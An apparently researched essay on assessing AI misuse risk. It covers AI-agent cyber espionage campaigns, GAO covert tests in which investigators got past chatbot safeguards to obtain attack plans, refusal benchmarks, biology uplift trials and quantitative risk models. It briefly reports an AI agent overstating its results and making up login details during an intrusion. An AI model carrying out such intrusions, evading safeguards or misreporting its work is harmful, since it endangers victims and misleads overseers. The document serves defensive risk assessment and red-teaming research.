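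Attackers also use models from different developers together. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io uncovered a campaign in June 2026 whose operators used both Anthropic's Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against governments and financial firms. A ban by either company would have left them with the other model. An assessment that considers only one developer's safeguards would therefore overstate how much a ban achieves.

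### Stages and bottlenecks

Cyber analysts usually divide an attack into stages using an existing framework, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain or MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. For espionage, the main stages are choosing a target, mapping its network, finding a weakness, getting in and moving around, and searching the stolen data for anything valuable. The analyst asks what limits the attacker at each stage.

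In a hypothetical operation, choosing the target takes 10 hours of skilled work, mapping the network and finding a way in takes 100, and reading the stolen files takes 40. A model that cuts the second step to 10 hours reduces the total from 150 hours to 60, so the same staff can run two and a half times as many operations. Even if the model did that step instantly, the total would only fall to 50. Most of the remaining time is spent reading the files, so the analyst should then ask whether the model can do that too.

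Espionage is unusual because a computer can do nearly every step, whereas the bottleneck in other attacks may be a restricted material. Some analysts also assign a probability to each stage, but they must first choose the stages, and any error in that choice affects the final estimate.

### The PPOu framework and the 2025 espionage case

A threat model produces claims that a particular actor could use a particular model for a particular attack. To test such claims, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates plausibility (can system X do malicious task Y at all?), performance (how well does it do Y?) and observed use (do people actually use X for Y?). An attack that works once may still be too expensive or unreliable to be worth an adversary's effort.

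AI-run cyber espionage is a good test case because evidence now exists at every level. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides much of the early evidence. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and over ten days it closed the accounts and notified victims and authorities.

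The case showed that such misuse was plausible, since an AI agent had done most of the work in real intrusions. A test before release might have shown this sooner. A negative result would have been harder to interpret, because testers can never be sure that a better prompt or better tools wouldn't have revealed the ability. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, counting a task as plausible if the model comes close enough that later improvements could let it succeed. The group's own engineering was an improvement of this sort, since it involved little new attack software and mainly connected Claude to standard open-source security tools.

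Performance is harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved major steps such as breaking in or choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is generous, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also had no comparison group, so the handful of successes in about 30 attempts doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much better the operators did than they would have with the same tools and no AI.

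Outsiders could check little because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses or file signatures, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Ars Technica reported within days that outside security researchers doubted the 90% figure, and one of them asked why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. The complaint about missing evidence is still valid, but doubts that such an operation was feasible look weaker now because other investigators have since found similar ones from different evidence.

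For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry advise asking what the model is used for, by whom and how often. The security company Trend Micro describes a group that broke into six Mexican government entities around New Year 2026, with an AI agent supporting it from first entry onward. AI can also play a smaller part. In *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, Greig (2026) reports on hackers who used AI while developing malware for a campaign that ran for nearly a year. An analyst who counts both cases as "AI-enabled espionage" will misjudge how often each kind of use occurs.

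### The campaign against Taiwan in July 2026

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published research on an intrusion into an unnamed Asian government. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that over about four days, up to eight AI agents working in parallel launched 12 waves of attacks, compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream based its findings on an archive of 1,395 files that the operation generated.

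Dream would not name the government. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times it was Taiwan. The article also points out that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses, while the attackers' messages were in Simplified Chinese. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July and said they had combined manual work with AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry's statement did not mention China, and Dream has not linked the campaign to any state.

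The government's statement supports the claim that AI agents took part in the attack, but not the most dramatic version of that claim. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by AsiaOne, replied in effect that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. The two descriptions can both be accurate if Huang is talking about how the attack was carried out and Thomas about who directed it. Both matter for a threat model, because the need for direction limits how many campaigns a small group can supervise, and execution determines how many skilled people each campaign needs.

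Dream's more specific claims need some caution. The company sells security to governments and declined to share its data with Reuters. Accounts of its findings also differ. Lagonsin writes that the intruders moved into a nuclear safety agency, while AsiaOne reports only that they scanned it for weaknesses.

If Dream is right about the method, performance had improved since 2025 in the area where it had been weakest. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed, which addresses the fabricated results that Anthropic had called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agents exploited familiar mistakes, including predictable passwords, rather than previously unknown software flaws, and tried other routes when one closed. They removed a bottleneck, the labour of finding and combining ordinary mistakes across a large network, so planners can learn little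 from the case about networks without such mistakes.

It also doesn't establish the attacker's capability level. Dream's Amir Becker stressed that every component was publicly available and that such an operation used to take a sophisticated team months of work. But assembling those components may still take an expert, and Thomas believed that a capable operator was in charge. Nobody has shown publicly that an OC1 amateur could run a campaign like this.

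By late 2026 such attacks no longer looked rare. On 30 November the US cyber agency CISA warned that attackers using AI-agent tools had broken into several federal civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026). CISA said the tools add scale and speed without changing the underlying tactics, which fits the Taiwanese evidence well. It advised agencies to put basics such as faster patching and multi-factor login in place before buying new products.

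### Widening the list of attacks

The PPOu framework works only for misuses that somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that can imitate voices and access aviation radio channels. Nobody will test whether it could cause a crash by impersonating a controller unless someone thinks to ask. They suggest finding such questions by asking experts in different fields, studying past incidents and existing lists of risks, considering what worries policymakers, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems.

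Scenario workshops put several of these experts in one room. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of one in Oxford that brought specialists in drones and counterterrorism together with AI researchers. A mixed group helps because an attack may require a combination of knowledge that no single specialist has. However, participants have no particular reason to try to beat the defences, and they tend to settle on scenarios that everyone finds plausible.

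A wargame supplies that reason, because one side wins by doing what the other hasn't prepared for. The US military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, which Micah Zenko recounts in his book *Red Team* (2015), shows both the value of this and how easily an organisation can lose it. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. He expected the American side to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then struck first with missiles and small boats, and in the simulation he sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier. Thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the remaining trials, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do for the rest of the exercise. He gave up his command in protest. Because of the restrictions, the later results couldn't show how the American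 force would fare against an enemy free to act as Van Riper had.

The exercise didn't involve AI, but the same approach can work for a threat model. The organisers can give the opposing players the model under assessment, or a description of what it can do, and let them look for uses that the analysts left out. A game like this can reveal more possible uses, but it can't show how likely they are. One team's success shows that a plan might work against those particular opponents, and another team might never have tried it.

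Structured challenge takes fewer resources. A reviewer from outside the team lists the assumptions behind the written threat model and asks what would make each one false. In a "premortem", the team imagines that the attack has already succeeded and explains how it happened. In early 2025, either exercise might have questioned the assumption that a state's hackers would not use an American company's model. This works only if the assumption is written down, which is another reason to describe the adversary in writing before testing begins.

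### What the list still misses

Analysts tend to imagine adversaries who resemble themselves, an error that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. They also show that a serious assessment can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activity. The analysts were right that the technology was dual-use, but wrong about who would misuse it and for what purpose.

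Analysts can roughly estimate how many attacks a list leaves out by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately, and one lists 20 attacks, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's attacks, so it has perhaps found half of all attacks. That implies a total of about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. The calculation assumes that the teams think independently. If they have the same training, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any attack that neither team would ever consider. A small overlap is therefore a clear sign that attacks are missing, but a large one may only reflect the teams' shared training.

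Observed cases correct some of these errors because they involve real adversaries, but they are biased towards adversaries who are easier to detect. Anthropic saw the 2025 group because it used Claude, and the company cannot see how other developers' models are used. Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, Hunt.io found 13 servers that held the operators' logs, and Trend Micro relied on leaked conversations. A careful service that ran its own model on its own machines would not have been detected in any of these ways.

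The distortion can be large. If there were 100 careful operations and 20 careless ones, and defenders detected 5% of the careful ones and half of the careless ones, the public record would show five careful operations and ten careless ones. Careless attackers would make up two-thirds of the known cases but only a sixth of the real ones, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that they carry out most AI-run espionage. Collecting more public reports doesn't help if they come from the same kinds of detection. It can even make the bias worse, according to research on cyber incident databases that Goldstein and Sastry cite.

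*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which deals with giving defenders earlier or better access to AI than attackers, acknowledges that full threat models are hard to build and recommends using a model's capability level as a stand-in for risk. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which grades cyber tasks by the expertise they require, from non-expert to nation-state. A high score is a warning even if analysts haven't thought of the particular attack. But two equally capable models get the same rating even if adversaries can download one and have no access to the other. A developer deciding how cautiously to release a model may accept this limitation, but a defence ministry deciding which networks to protect first still has to work out who would attack them and how.

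## What can red-teaming and controlled trials show?

A threat model contains testable claims, for example that a chatbot would enable an untrained person to do laboratory work. Testers have five main methods, listed roughly in order of how much a result can establish about an adversary.

| Method | What testers do | What a positive result establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge benchmark | Put exam-style questions to the model | The model has relevant knowledge |
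| Capability test with safeguards removed | Give an unrestricted model a whole task | The model can do that task |
| Safeguard test | Try to get harmful help from the model as customers use it | The protections fail against those testers' methods |
| Red-team exercise with and without a model | Have people plan attacks, and ask experts to grade the plans | The model improves plans |
| Randomised trial of uplift | Assign people by lot to work with or without the model | The model improves what people achieve at that task |

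Only the last two include people working without the model, so only they can measure uplift.

### Questions and tasks

Knowledge benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, and models do very well on them. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But experts wrote those questions in the right technical terms and included the relevant facts, whereas a novice whose experiment fails has to notice the failure and describe it before a model can help.

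Capability tests come closer to real work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave five AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked them to propose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but sensible experiment would lose marks. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, is looking for partners, so it has an incentive to point out a gap it could help close.

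Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI gave the institute models without guardrails in 2025, along with prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested the safeguards of the four most-used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November.

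Every platform produced a plan with a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours. In all four tests, the platform refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards each time with commonly known techniques.

GAO then checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). It checked only the parts that it could validate safely, and concluded that all four plans contained enough to carry out an attack. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports errors in the plans: one had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. Such errors might defeat a careless attacker,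 but a careful one could find them by visiting the site. Nobody built or attempted anything, so "viable" is an informed judgement about the written plans.

In reply, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously, but it could not verify the results. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. They probably have, but without a retest nobody outside the companies can tell whether the same techniques would still work.

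The investigators ran each test once and did not reveal which platform gave which result, so the findings cannot be used to rank the companies. They are still good evidence that safeguards are weak. If these techniques worked only half the time, the chance of four successes in four attempts would be one in sixteen. The tests also show that a model can do the malicious task at all, which Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility.

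The tests do not establish uplift. GAO says on its summary page that the information was not new but that the platforms assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". That is a claim about uplift, but the tests had no comparison group, such as a similar team timed using a search engine. The claim may well be right, since language models are good at gathering and organising scattered information. But people bombed buildings and shot at electrical substations long before chatbots existed, and the tests cannot show how many more could do so now.

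Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, said the threat was "no longer theoretical". Real cases offer better support for that statement. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases don't show whether the gunmen would have managed without it.

### Refusals by open-weight and closed models

In September 2026, the company Scale AI ran a larger comparison of refusals, this time for cyberattacks. It sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Another AI model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such a reply to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

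Scale sells red-teaming, and its customers include frontier AI developers. It benefits when testing looks necessary, and some of the closed models that did well may belong to its clients. The gap between 44% and less than 1% is so large that I would expect an independent tester to find a gap too, but I trust the exact figures less.

The test probably understates what a persistent user can get, because each prompt was a single message and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request that fails. Even a rate just under 1% would mean up to 18 usable replies. The chance to retry may partly explain why GAO's investigators, who had hours to spend on each platform, succeeded every time, though the two tests also differed in subject and date.

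The refusal rate matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. The 44% figure applies only to the version the developer released. A planner should assume that a capable adversary will get whatever the model can produce, and should look at capability tests rather than refusal rates.

Scale also grades each reply by how much work it leaves for the user, and calls this "capability uplift". A user given an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while one given working code only has to supply a target. This is a sensible way to grade a reply's seriousness, but it doesn't measure uplift as defined here because it doesn't compare the reply with what the user could have found elsewhere.

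### Attack plans with and without a model

In an early RAND red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one observed. But with only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and its models dated from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

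Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger exercise on an unreleased frontier model. Most of the 527 participants had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote their plans without it on the first day and revised them with it on the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

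The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure, the model had to produce a statistically significant increase in scores of at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

In all four fields, however, experts rated some of the model's instructions as equal to those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A test of answer quality alone would have indicated a risk in all four fields, whereas the comparison with internet search indicated a risk in only one. Capability and uplift therefore need separate tests.

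In the second comparison, participants who revised their plans had an extra day as well as the model, and no group had an extra day without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional time. The extra time alone could not have produced a finding of uplift, because the standard also required better new plans. But because the standard is strict, a planner relying on its results could overlook partial uplift. In chemistry, for instance, revised plans improved on operational measures but not on technical ones, and the study counts this as no material uplift.

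Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a repeat of the test found no field above the threshold. Developers ought to use such results this way, although Amazon was judging its own product. Three of the four scenarios assumed a lone attacker with $7,500, so the results provide little evidence about states or organised groups. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are untested judgements.

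### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how well people performed hands-on biology tasks. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

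The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals and safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

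That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, so the trial gives no reason to think that the models made people less likely to complete the tasks.

The trial also cannot rule out that the models made people considerably better. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had sized the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates than the trial found. With only nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a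 rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The secondary outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but the researchers did not correct for making several such comparisons. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

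Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task of this kind would be about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the trial as a whole seems to fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

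The five successes without AI show that some complete beginners could do the core tasks with a search engine and online videos, given a laboratory and supplies. A small uplift from AI therefore doesn't imply a small risk. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, helped fund the trial, and its members benefit from a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Independent randomisation and blind assessment also left little room for influence.

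### Work on a computer, and newer models

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with language models also beat experts who had no AI.

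The study involved only 57 people. Ten of them alternated between working with and without models, in a fixed rather than random order. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the claim that novices outperformed them is less well supported than the comparison between novices. Scale AI, which co-led the study, has the same commercial interest here as in its refusal tests. Still, the effect is large even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

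Both studies used models of about the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The kind of work probably explains much of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices could miss the people a model helps most.

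Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the laboratory result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. No full repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest study is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in which RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the 2025 models frequently gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate.

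This weakens a popular explanation of the 2025 result, that novices failed because laboratory skill comes only from practice. The original trial also gives reason to doubt that explanation. Participants did well at cell culture, which depends heavily on technique, but struggled with molecular cloning, the assembly of DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Newer models may therefore help most at a step where the older ones failed. But nobody has measured whether their better advice improves novices' results in the laboratory. The 2025 figures are now a poor estimate of what current models add, and a planner who relies on them for reassurance is taking a considerable risk.

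### Why tests err in both directions

Testers often fail to elicit everything a model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full performance. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A highly motivated adversary could practise for longer or recruit someone who already knows how to use the tools.

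Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst case, partly because they didn't test specialised biology systems or models connected to laboratory automation. Their 39 sessions also total only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined group could spend a year. But more time would also help people without a model, so it is more certain to raise capability than uplift.

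Benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it would be in practice, because their questions usually have one right answer and no irrelevant facts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. For example, a model can interpret a published image well but do badly on a novice's blurred one.

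Supplied materials also make an adversary look more capable. Participants in the Active Site trial did not have to set up a laboratory, buy equipment or avoid police attention. They also did the tasks separately and never had to make the whole process work from start to finish. With these added demands, their success rates would almost certainly have been lower.

The effect of supplied materials on uplift is harder to judge. A trial that provides everything leaves out some of the most important help if a model is good at finding suppliers and organising a project, but a model may add little if the missing steps depend on money and physical access. Amazon's exercise asked participants to plan how they would acquire materials, but only on paper, and the Active Site trial began after that stage. Neither study followed the same people from planning through acquisition to laboratory work.

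## How is a test result turned into an estimate of risk?

If a trial found that a model doubled the share of novices who could grow a virus, a defence ministry still wouldn't know how many more epidemics to expect. The trial doesn't measure how many people would try to cause one, what else could stop them, or how much harm a successful attack would do. A benchmark score is even less informative because it doesn't measure what people achieve with the model.

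Developers mostly don't turn test results into estimates of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that frontier companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and assign safeguards to each threshold. The frameworks don't estimate the harm those capabilities could cause, so a company can't show how much of it the safeguards prevent. Two research organisations have tried to estimate this harm, SaferAI for cyberattacks and GovAI for bioterrorism. Both split the risk into factors, estimate each factor with and without AI, and multiply the estimates.

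### Multiplying the factors

In an invented example, fifty criminal groups each attack four firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2m. AI then raises every factor a little.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
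| Damage per success | $2m | $2.5m | × 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $20m | $72m | × 3.6 |

The expected damage more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than 60%. If the test had measured only the chance of success, the new estimate of expected damage would have been $32m.

An attack often has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages and a 70% chance at each, 17% of attacks succeed. If the chance at each stage rises to 80%, 33% succeed. An improvement that looks modest in a test of any one stage can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks when it occurs at every stage.

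Errors multiply as well. If each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The product is uncertain by a factor of about nine, because on a logarithmic scale the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors (3² = 9 for four factors). The $72m estimate could be anything from $8m to about $650m. If all the errors run in the same direction, perhaps because the same experts overrate AI throughout, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴).

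### The SaferAI cyber models

SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, applied this arithmetic to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the wider problem.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and harm.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.
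4. Choose benchmarks whose scores could indicate how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the result.

The researchers' most detailed scenario was ransomware attacks on small and medium firms, in which criminals steal a firm's files, encrypt them and demand payment. They assumed that, without AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8m of damage per success, for a total of $102m a year. They calculated the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

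As a check, they calculated the income these figures imply for the criminals. Each ten-person group would collect about $2.1m a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people in the trade all earned at that rate, the total would be about $600m. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813m for 2024. The comparison gives some reassurance about the result of multiplying the factors together, but less about each factor, since twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same total.

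The researchers used two benchmarks to account for AI. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the researchers made one with the help of a language model and had a human expert check part of it.

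The researchers then had to estimate how far up each ranking the best AI at the time could get. The BountyBench calculation shows how rough this was. The best system had solved five of the 47 tasks, those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to do the fourteen easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed twelve of those fourteen and solved three harder tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, and it's hard to see what else they could have done with a single ranking.

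### Human and simulated experts

No data connect a Cybench score to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs, so experts have to estimate the relationship. SaferAI used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss each other's reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached took part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each pairing of ten factors with five benchmark tasks. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Between the two rounds, the experts met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

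Some of the disagreements were about criminals more than about AI. Several experts doubted better tools would bring in many new gangs, because the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade isn't technical. LockBit, a large operation, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought new groups could start without backing from a large operation. Experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. Some expected AI to automate the slowest work, while others asked whether gangs would want the extra police attention that more attacks would bring.

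The experts also found some questions hard to connect with the benchmarks. For instance, SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay, because results on its cryptography exercises give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files. But a model that is good at cryptography may be no better at negotiating a ransom. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, the researchers agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation, and say they are adding more realistic tests and records of real incidents.

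The human panel covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario, because a full study takes weeks or months of specialists' time. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

The two panels can be compared on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but eight of the nine results depend on the simulated one.

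*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some support for simulated panels. It tested them on three cybersecurity benchmarks, including the two SaferAI used, and reports encouraging results for calibration, response to evidence and agreement with human experts. But benchmark results can be checked, and predicting them well is only weak evidence that a simulated panel can estimate how many gangs will exist next year.

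The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines uncertain numbers by repeatedly drawing random values for them. In each round, the program picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and recorded the result. The spread of the results after 100,000 rounds shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert per round matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

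### What the cyber models found

| Attacker's level | Attack and target | Estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Invoice fraud against smaller firms and banks | Higher, with the largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Theft and sale of logins | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading a bank's or company's online services | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small and medium firms | Higher |
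| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

SaferAI chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increase in seven of the nine doesn't mean that AI makes seven-ninths of cyberattacks worse.

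The two decreases aren't good evidence that AI gets in attackers' way either. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead a highly skilled team, but part of the fall comes from how the simulation treats uncertainty. For quantities, it uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the range without AI is 5 to 45 attacks, with 10 most likely, the mean is 15. If a simulated expert then gives a range of 8 to 12 with AI and keeps 10 as the most likely value, the mean drops to 10. The estimated risk falls by a third, although the expert has not said that AI changes anything. SaferAI noticed that its simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way.

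For ransomware attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' most likely number of attacking groups rose from 10 without AI to 12 with the AI of late 2025, and to 18 with an AI able to do the hardest benchmark tasks. The 90% ranges were 4 to 58 groups and 5 to 64, so the uncertainty is far larger than the increase. The human panel's results were also very lopsided. Their mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, which happens when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected damage.

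None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. If that is right, an evaluator who measures only the chance of success will often miss much of the change, as in the invented example.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers and suggests using the models to compare risks and set priorities. This is sound advice, but comparisons between scenarios are also unreliable when the size of the simulated panel's errors differs between them. The models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, with no effective safeguards. They measure harm only in dollars, which is a poor way to measure a country's loss when a rival steals its missile designs.

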